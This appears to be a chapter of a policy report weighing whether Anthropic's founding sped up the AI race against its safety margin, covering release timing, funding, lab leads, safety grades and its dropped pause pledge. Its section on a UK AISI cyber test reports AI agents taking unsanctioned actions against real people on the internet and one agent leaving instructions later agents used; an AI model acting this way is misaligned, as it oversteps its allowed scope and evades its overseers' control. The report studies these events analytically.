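So far we have only assumed figures for how much time the field loses when a careful lab speeds it up. To estimate that time, we need to look at a real company. Anthropic is the obvious test case because its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and gave safety as their reason for starting a competitor.

The break-even calculation depends on how much later dangerous AI would arrive if Anthropic had never existed. Nobody can observe that world, so people rely on launch schedules, hiring and how quickly labs overtake one another. The delay may also differ depending on whether the question is about founding the company in 2021, when few firms were training very large language models, or keeping it at the frontier in 2026.

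### The case for entry

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, made the case for a lab that is only moderately competitive but worries much more than its peers about whether AI systems will do what people intend. (He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders.) Such a lab, he argued, earns money that can pay for safety research and works out security and governance practices, which other companies find easier to copy than to invent. People who fear the technology gain experience there that makes them influential in government or at other firms. In his view, the lab need not speed anyone up much if it never releases a model more advanced than those already on the market. If it did get several months ahead, it could use its best systems to work on safety.

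Karnofsky also called helping an AI lab the riskiest option on his list, because outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will be careful later, and until AI is truly dangerous, those leaders can always argue for moving fast now to stay relevant. But he rejected the objection that careful people should stay out because the world would be better if everyone did. Most people who build AI don't share their fears about it, so they won't stop just because careful people stay out.

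Amodei thinks recruiting helps spread good practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. thezvi likes this but worries that some candidates name a practice only to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

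Other defenders argue that without Anthropic, the frontier labs would have been OpenAI and Google, which might have run fewer safety tests and lobbied harder against regulation. On this view, Anthropic may have sped up the field somewhat and still have lowered the risk at every lab.

### The case against entry

Critics begin their case with events before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several later founders of Anthropic worked with him. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei pressed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once. He argued that OpenAI should build quickly and then hold the model back while it worked on safety. OpenAI instead began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and the rival lab DeepMind responded by moving more resources into language models. So the plan to gain a lead and use it to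 be cautious had already failed once, because the people who built the lead did not control what OpenAI did with it.

The critics also point to Anthropic's own conduct. In March 2023 the company said it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. A month later, a leaked pitch to investors described a plan to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic later released features that ChatGPT lacked, including an agent that could operate a web browser. The critics accept that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI but don't think that is the right standard.

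They also expect a careful lab to make it harder to slow AI development. It has to attract investors and staff, which is difficult while calling loudly for development to stop. Its reputation may also reassure the public and weaken the demand for strict laws. Karnofsky replied that large companies have often supported rules that slow their whole industry. Amodei's essay of November 2026 gives his reply some support, since its five principles for legislation include speed limits on AI that improves itself and pacing frontier development more broadly.

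The work on GPT-3 shouldn't count toward an estimate of how much Anthropic's entry sped up the field, because it would have happened anyway. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept building larger models there. But the work is relevant to what we should expect from the next group of worried researchers who want to get ahead.

### Product releases that hurry rivals

The best-documented case of Anthropic hurrying a rival involves the first version of its chatbot, Claude, which it trained in early 2022 but didn't release. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company feared starting an arms race, and that holding back was "very commercially expensive".

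OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to four people cited in an Inside Retail story. In mid-November 2022, rumors of Anthropic's project prompted Altman to act, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. GPT-4 followed on March 14, so the rumors may have brought the chatbot's release forward by about three and a half months.

If this account is right, a lab can provoke its rivals without releasing anything, and Karnofsky's rule of never releasing the most advanced model is not enough to keep the acceleration small. But March was only one of the options OpenAI discussed, and Google or someone else might also have given Altman a reason to hurry that winter.

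An earlier chatbot also does not necessarily mean earlier dangerous AI. In a 2023 debate with a critic, Karnofsky argued that the technology behind ChatGPT already existed and that its release probably didn't change the date of GPT-4. The labs active at the time had enough money to work at close to full speed in the months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Investors may also respond to visible capabilities, in which case GPT-4 would have attracted much of the same money in March. ChatGPT's early release also got policymakers' attention sooner, which matters to anyone who hopes for regulation.

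The critic answered that ChatGPT's launch also brought forward investment, hiring and demand for computing power, each of which speeds up the next round of progress. He therefore treated the months gained by the product as the minimum speedup. Karnofsky did not see how the effect could grow. If these things were going to happen anyway, moving them three months earlier brings the result forward by three months. Karnofsky seems to be right unless the early rush also made later growth permanently faster, for example by drawing in a company that would otherwise have stayed out.

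OpenAI's internal schedules could settle part of this by showing whether the rumors changed only the launch date or also when the company started training its next models.

A similar argument followed the release of Claude 3 in early 2024. One defender of the release thought OpenAI was unlikely to release its next model earlier in response, because it needed a model better than Claude 3 and so could hardly save time on training. Google had also published strong results for Gemini Ultra first, so Claude 3 could be responsible only for whatever pressure it added. If OpenAI did save three months, the time would probably come out of safety testing or product work. Losing that time would still count as harm from acceleration, even if powerful AI arrived no sooner.

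Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the research group Epoch AI dates a faster trend in AI capabilities from early 2024. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run as the leading model around then, which gives critics some reason to suspect that its release sped up the field. But OpenAI developed its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in the same year, and the timing alone can't separate the effects of the two.

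### Money and staff

A new lab speeds up the field through money and staff only if it brings in funds or people that the field would not otherwise have had. Anthropic may well have done so in its early years, because its first large investors included wealthy people worried about AI safety who would probably not have paid OpenAI or Google to build larger models. Critics add that hardly anyone outside OpenAI was investing huge sums in language models before ChatGPT.

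By 2026, investment in AI was so large that one company's absence would probably have slowed the field less than in earlier years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that investors' hopes for AI underpin roughly 40% of the stock market. Without Anthropic, investors could still have put their money into many other AI companies.

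Critics say that dozens of people do capability research at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google. Amodei, by contrast, describes recruiting candidates who had offers from several AI companies, and hiring them changes where researchers work without adding any to the field. A survey asking employees which job they would have taken instead would show how many belong to each group. The equivalent test for funding is whether investors who missed a round at one lab put the same amount into another.

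In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky said that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. His point about recruiting suggests that many of Anthropic's staff would stay in the field. The better chance of winning is weaker evidence that rivals would keep up their speed, because they could welcome the withdrawal and still slow down, as rivals do in Gan's simulated race when one lab almost drops out.

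Another defense is that a careful lab may increase safety spending by a much larger proportion than capability spending. One defender supposed that the world spends $200 billion a year on making AI more capable and $0.1 billion on making it safe. If a new company raised these amounts to $210 billion and $1 billion, capability spending would grow by 5% and safety spending tenfold. The dollar figures are only illustrative, but actual spending is lopsided enough for the argument to matter. In Gan's model, doubling the speed at which every lab learns about safety would more than offset the risk from a third racing lab. Tenfold spending could double that speed even with steeply diminishing returns, provided that the new lab shared its results and the others used them.

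Critics reply that safety research may depend on a few insights that have to come in order, in which case more money would do little to speed it up. Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, which Amodei and several colleagues developed at OpenAI as a safety technique, helped turn language models into products people pay for.

### Published techniques

Anthropic's founders revealed more to competitors before they started the company than after. In January 2020, while at OpenAI, several of them published the "scaling laws" for language models, which relate a model's performance to its size, the amount of data and the computing power. Competitors could use these to decide how much to spend. Later that year, several of the founders also helped publish the GPT-3 paper, which showed the results of scaling up.

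Even a lab that publishes little can leak ideas when staff talk at parties or change employers, and outsiders can work out some design details by querying a model. A product also shows rivals what is possible and where to look. The 2024 defender of Claude 3 took this last route most seriously and thought it might speed up the field by three months at worst. But he doubted that Claude 3 contained any advance that OpenAI didn't already have.

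To show that Anthropic sped up its rivals, one would need a method that appeared first at Anthropic and evidence that rivals adopted it sooner than they would have found it themselves. Anthropic seems not to have had this effect with reasoning models, because OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had revealed most of the approach before much leaked from Anthropic.

### AI that speeds up AI research

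By 2026, the most worrying way for a lab to speed up the field was to use its own models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, since engineers may use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before.

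Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos internally before offering access to outsiders. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the size of the productivity gain from the model as something researchers can and should measure. Its author would expect very capable AI much sooner if the gain were as large as claimed, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the gain were small.

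Test scores are also inconclusive. According to Todd, outsiders estimate that Mythos sits on the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 tests of AI models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more internal tests, Mythos represents about six months of progress in two. So the pace had either tripled or not changed, depending on the tests. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, but Mythos came too early for its scores to test that claim.

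Even a large gain at Anthropic would first speed up Anthropic, and so raise its chance of winning as well as the harm from a faster race. The gain would reach other labs through competitive pressure, and through sales if their engineers use Claude to write code. A lab could measure the direct gain by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams before others and comparing their progress. The effect on rivals is harder to measure, but one sign would be faster progress at other labs soon after a much better coding model goes on sale.

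Announcing the plan may itself do harm. Some critics think Anthropic's work on automation shortens the remaining time only a little, because other labs are doing the same work. But they also think that a company openly seeking a durable lead through self-improving AI makes other companies and governments race more aggressively. In the static race model, this would be an increase in enmity.

### Estimates in months

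Few people have put a number on any of this, and their numbers measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | Time lost | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's critic, 2023 | 3 to 5 months, probably growing | Anthropic's effect on when transformative AI arrives | A guess, mostly from the belief that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out early |
| Karnofsky, 2023 | No figure, but small | Any one careful lab in a field with many others | The number of well-funded competitors |
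| Defender of Claude 3, 2024 | None likely, 3 months at worst | The release of one model | OpenAI's schedule and what rivals could learn |
| Critic of the founders' record | At least a few years | OpenAI's effect on the arrival of a product like ChatGPT | A reading of how little other companies were doing |

*All four are personal judgments. The last concerns OpenAI and covers years before Anthropic existed.*

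Karnofsky and his critic disagree less than their tone suggests. Karnofsky said he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022. By 2023 he thought one more lab would do much less damage, because ChatGPT had already started the rush. His critic's figure of 3 to 5 months also came mostly from the period around ChatGPT. Both can therefore accept that a careful lab sped up the field more before the rush than after it. They still disagree about whether an earlier product made the danger arrive earlier.

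If we accept the midpoint of the critic's figure, four months, the harm still depends on how much those months mattered. They fell well before the takeoff period, and the value of a month that early varies enormously in Gan's model. Suppose the baseline risk is 75% and researchers learn half as much in such a month as they would during takeoff. If the rush also brought the chips forward, losing four months adds about 5 points of risk, and a lab with a one-in-three chance of displacing its rival needs a safety margin of about 16 points to break even. If the chips would have arrived on the same dates anyway, the added risk is about 0.6 points and the margin about 2. If nothing researchers learned in 2023 carries over to the systems that matter, losing the months adds no risk. (These conversions are this report's own.) Better evidence on whether Anthropic increased demand for chips would therefore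 be at least as useful as a better estimate of the months lost.

### How long anyone stays in front

Evidence on *w*, the chance that the careful lab builds the decisive system in a rival's place, is just as indirect. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus took over in early 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

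At least four Anthropic models have taken the lead, including Claude 3 Opus and, in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5 took it in June 2026 with a score of 161, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani reported this as Anthropic's first lead since 2024, but Epoch's own table also shows Claude Opus 4.6 setting a record in February 2026. With 17 changes in the lead overall, this crude count gives a *w* of roughly one in four.

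The count could be misleading in either direction. Labs hold the lead so briefly that knowing who leads in one month does little to predict who will lead six months later. The index also covers only models that the public or outside testers can use, while the decisive system may first exist inside a lab. And if AI soon does most AI research, whichever lab is ahead when that happens might pull away for good, in which case a long record of narrow leads would be a poor guide to the final lead.

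The same figures show that a leader has little time for caution, since seven weeks is less than the two-month minimum in Greenblatt's Plan C. A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models does, but only by continuing to release better models, which is the opposite of using its lead to slow down.

American labs have more room to slow down if they act together. Epoch AI finds that all the models at the frontier of its index since 2023 have come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. With gaps like these, the lab that would most likely have led in Anthropic's place is another American company, although Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop. Anthropic's safety margin therefore has to be measured mainly against OpenAI and Google.

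### Why a crowded frontier may lower both a and w

The leading lab now changes often, which is a partial defense of Anthropic. If labs speed up because a rival has overtaken them, removing one lab only delays that reaction until another lab takes the lead. At the recent pace, the delay would typically be weeks, but during GPT-4's year in the lead it could have been many months. A single release therefore probably speeds up the field less now than it would have in 2023, although a lab that makes several such releases a year could still speed it up by a month or more in total.

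But crowding also makes the careful lab less likely to win. The break-even margin depends on *a* divided by *w*, so a crowded field helps the case for entry only if *a* falls proportionally more than *w*. In an example made up for this reference, each month of speedup adds one point of risk. A careful lab that enters as the second competitor, speeds up the field by six months and has an even chance of winning needs a margin of 12 points. If it enters as the fifth, speeds up the field by one month and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it needs only 5 points. If the fifth lab still speeds up the field by 2.4 months, it needs 12 points again.

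The frontier may also have few serious competitors. Karnofsky's critic argued in 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic had no serious rivals in deployed systems, because Google had hardly competed since ChatGPT appeared. He thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have gone longer between models. Three years later, the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also sees two companies dominating progress and expects the others to struggle to catch up.

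If he is right, Anthropic's chance of winning could be close to one half, and it would need only half the safety margin it would need with a chance of one quarter. But Anthropic would also be OpenAI's main competitor, and the argument that somebody else would provoke OpenAI within weeks would no longer hold. So defenders of Anthropic can't assume both the high *w* of a two-company race and the low *a* of a crowded one.

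## Evidence on the size and durability of the safety margin

Anthropic needs a safety margin of between zero and about 16 percentage points, depending on how much four lost months mattered. Its actual margin is at least as uncertain.

No AI lab has caused a global catastrophe, so we can't compare labs by their accident rates, as regulators can with airlines that have flown a great many flights. The margin also concerns a system that nobody has built yet, under competitive pressure that may be worse than today's, and measuring it requires knowing what another lab would have done in the same position.

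The safety margin depends on the absolute level of danger, so even a reliable measure of relative safety would not be enough to determine it. Suppose tests could show that the careful lab's cumulative hazard is a fifth lower than its rival's. If the rival's risk is 75%, the careful lab's is 67% and the margin is 8 points, but if the rival's risk is 10%, the margin is only 1.9 points. (These figures are this reference's own.) Informed estimates of the absolute level of danger differ by a factor of ten or more.

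### Grades for safety practices

The broadest comparison of labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, which covered 37 indicators, and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

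| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

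*Grades from the Future of Life Institute for five of the nine companies.*

Anthropic came first, 2.01 points ahead of xAI but only 0.38 ahead of OpenAI, which is more likely to be the lab that Anthropic displaces. Most of the lead over OpenAI comes from governance, information sharing and current harms. Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, the area closest to the probability of catastrophe, since it covers a company's plans for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used in-house and its safety research.

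The real gap could be larger or smaller than the grades suggest. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot verify it, so an open lab may get credit for practices that a secretive lab also follows. The institute can't see how much each lab spends on protecting its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and it warns that its method may undervalue safety culture. If Anthropic's real advantage lies in how its staff behave when nobody is watching, the index would mostly miss it. Nobody knows how many percentage points of risk a grade point corresponds to.

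### Tests of several labs' models

To compare how models behave, an outside tester has to give the same task to models from several labs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026, and the results were unfavorable to the careful lab.

AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs on two simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs an AI agent went beyond its task and took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no real-world harm from them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

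Comparing runs is fairer than comparing actions, because one persistent agent took a large share of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%). The other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43 (21%). If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50, by this reference's calculation. But they were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

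Other features of the test also limit what we can conclude from it:

- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and allowed open internet access, so the results don't describe the products that customers use.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. If one model got more of those runs than another, the comparison is unfair.
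- A more capable model may find routes that a weaker one would miss. That makes it more dangerous, but it doesn't show that its developer took less care.

AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings, or how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. The test is too narrow to show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than OpenAI's, but the result makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's training already gives it a large safety margin.

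OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents in 2026 in which their models went beyond their authorized scope during testing. The number of incidents each lab reports doesn't show which lab is safer, because it depends on how closely the lab checks. Suppose two labs' models misbehave equally often, but one lab reviews 80% of its logs and the other 20%. The first lab will find four times as many incidents, and will look four times as dangerous if both report everything they find. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that four advocacy groups sued five AI developers, including Anthropic, in November 2026, alleging that none of the five can reliably control its systems.

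### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A safety margin is useful only if it lasts until somebody builds the decisive system. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models reached certain capability levels before it had the matching safeguards. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic (2026) said in a public post that the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but passing did not prove that the danger was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. A company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for later models on its own, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers.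 Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes has not yet arisen.

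In terms of the break-even formula, Anthropic claims that keeping *m* high would push *w* towards zero. That is plausible but leaves out how rivals respond. In Gan's simulated race, the other labs slow down when one lab nearly stops, and the risk falls even though that lab almost never wins.

The new commitments depend on what competitors do. Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has built, or is about to build, a model that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own match theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other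 circumstances.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a careful lab is supposed to be most valuable. Such a race also seems likely, since recent leads have lasted a few weeks.

### How critics read the change

The research organization GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. But thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any lab worthless. He also asks why other labs should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

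That question matters for *b*, the amount by which a careful lab lowers everyone's risk when others copy it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first one within months. If rivals copy a careful lab's promises, they may also copy its decisions to weaken them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause alone. This doesn't show that any of them copied another, since all four face the same competition.

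In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which now has more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". "Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. Even if the conclusion is right, Anthropic's safety margin could still be positive, because the company only has to be safer than the lab it displaces. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement a few months after his institute's index ranked Anthropic first.

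### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the pledge. It paused some training in summer 2026, and in November it postponed training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It is using the time to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values) and to make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects.

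The six-week delay is nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, which is seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose a typical lead by waiting that long. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic stays cautious under competition. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has a safety margin over OpenAI, which also paused training in 2026.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays". But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. If investors reward caution, a lab needs less principle to stay cautious, so its safety margin should last longer, provided investors don't change their minds.

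The same announcement gives a rough idea of how much less a lab will do alone than under a common rule. Amodei proposes a common waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help develop the next one, while Anthropic will try 14 days on its own.

### What a shrinking margin does to the sum

All the available evidence about the margin comes from before the decisive moment. If competition removes k points of the margin by then, a lab that has a margin of m₀ today breaks even only if

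m₀ > a/w + k

With 3 points of added risk from acceleration and a 25% chance of displacing the rival, the break-even margin was 12 points. If pressure reduces the margin by 4 points, the lab needs a 16-point margin today, and if pressure halves it, the lab needs 24 points.

Anthropic's new commitments suggest a margin that depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose the margin is 20 points when the careful lab wins with a clear lead and 5 points when it wins narrowly. To average 12 points, it must have a clear lead in at least 47% of its wins. If it has one in only a quarter of them, the average falls to 8.75 points and its entry raises the overall risk by 0.8 points. (These examples are this reference's own.)

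The margin is a difference between labs, so it doesn't shrink if rivals relax their standards as fast as the careful lab does. The index shows some sign of this. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+ overall. OpenAI has since slipped to a C, while Anthropic has kept its C+. But if every lab relaxes because the careful lab made the race more intense, the extra risk belongs in *a*, and entry becomes harder to justify even though the margin is intact.

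### Judging one's own carefulness

Since outsiders can't measure the margin, a lab deciding whether to enter or stay relies largely on its own opinion of it. Amodei admits to many mistakes but thinks that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its safety goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. That may well be true, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

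People often overrate their own carefulness. In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students how safely they drove compared with the rest of their group, and 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people decide whether to enter a market with limited room. More people entered when profits depended on skill than when they depended on luck. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count, apparently because they forgot that their competitors had done the same.

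The founders of a safety-focused lab are also self-selected, and they may compare themselves with a careless rival who is mostly imaginary. But running an AI company is very different from driving or playing trivia games. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate themselves below average at tasks they find difficult, and making advanced AI safe is very difficult. So it is uncertain whether any particular lab overrates or underrates itself.

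### Honest mistakes by many possible entrants

Too many labs can enter even if none is biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value with some error. The action goes ahead if just one person thinks it worthwhile, so the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic error, and that error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

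An example made up for this report applies this to careful labs. Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to found a lab, and none has any true safety margin. Their estimates of their own margins are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A group enters if it estimates its margin at 12 points or more, the break-even figure used above.

Each group has an 11.51% chance of seeing such a margin. The chance that at least one enters is therefore

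1 − (1 − 0.1151)^10

or about 71%. The groups that enter believe, on average, that they have a margin of 17 points. Each one adds 3 points of risk by speeding up the race and removes none.

The founders in this example are sincere and have reasoned correctly from what they saw. But the groups that did not think they would be safer than their rivals never founded a lab, so a lab's sincere belief that it is safer is weaker evidence than it seems.

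The result depends on how many groups could enter and how correlated their errors are. With three groups instead of ten, the chance is 31%. With ten groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same arguments, it is 44%.

### Shared judgment and outside audits

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position share what they know, or defer to the judgment of the group. If the ten groups averaged their estimates and acted only on the average, the chance of a mistaken entry would fall below one in 10,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 5%, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

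A group acting alone could instead require a larger apparent margin, in case it is the one being too optimistic, or ask an outside auditor for a second estimate. The table compares these options, including the chance that each would let in a lab whose true margin is 20 points.

| Rule for entering | At least one of ten labs with no margin enters | A lab with a true margin of 20 points enters |
|---|---|---|
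| Own estimate is at least 12 points | 71% | 79% |
| Own estimate is at least 22.5 points | 12% | 40% |
| Own estimate and an auditor's are both at least 12 points | 12% | 62% |

*Calculated for this reference, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 10 points for labs and auditors alike.*

The auditor in the last row is no more accurate than the labs. Even so, adding its second opinion excludes as many labs with no safety margin as the much stricter threshold does, and fewer of the labs that would do good.

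This works only if the auditor's errors are independent of the lab's, which is hard to arrange when the lab supplies the evidence. Money can also compromise independence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of organizations that work on AI safety, and that fear of losing their funding discourages these organizations from criticizing the company. At least some still do, since the center is itself an AI safety organization and led the November statement against Anthropic.

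Anthropic has accepted some outside scrutiny. Under its policy, reviewers without major conflicts of interest would see its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their findings. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve them. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees.

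An auditor who sees only one company can estimate its risk but not its safety margin over a rival. Audits under the White House Accord have the same limitation, because each company hires its own auditor. To estimate the margin, the same auditors would need equal access to Anthropic and to the labs it might displace.
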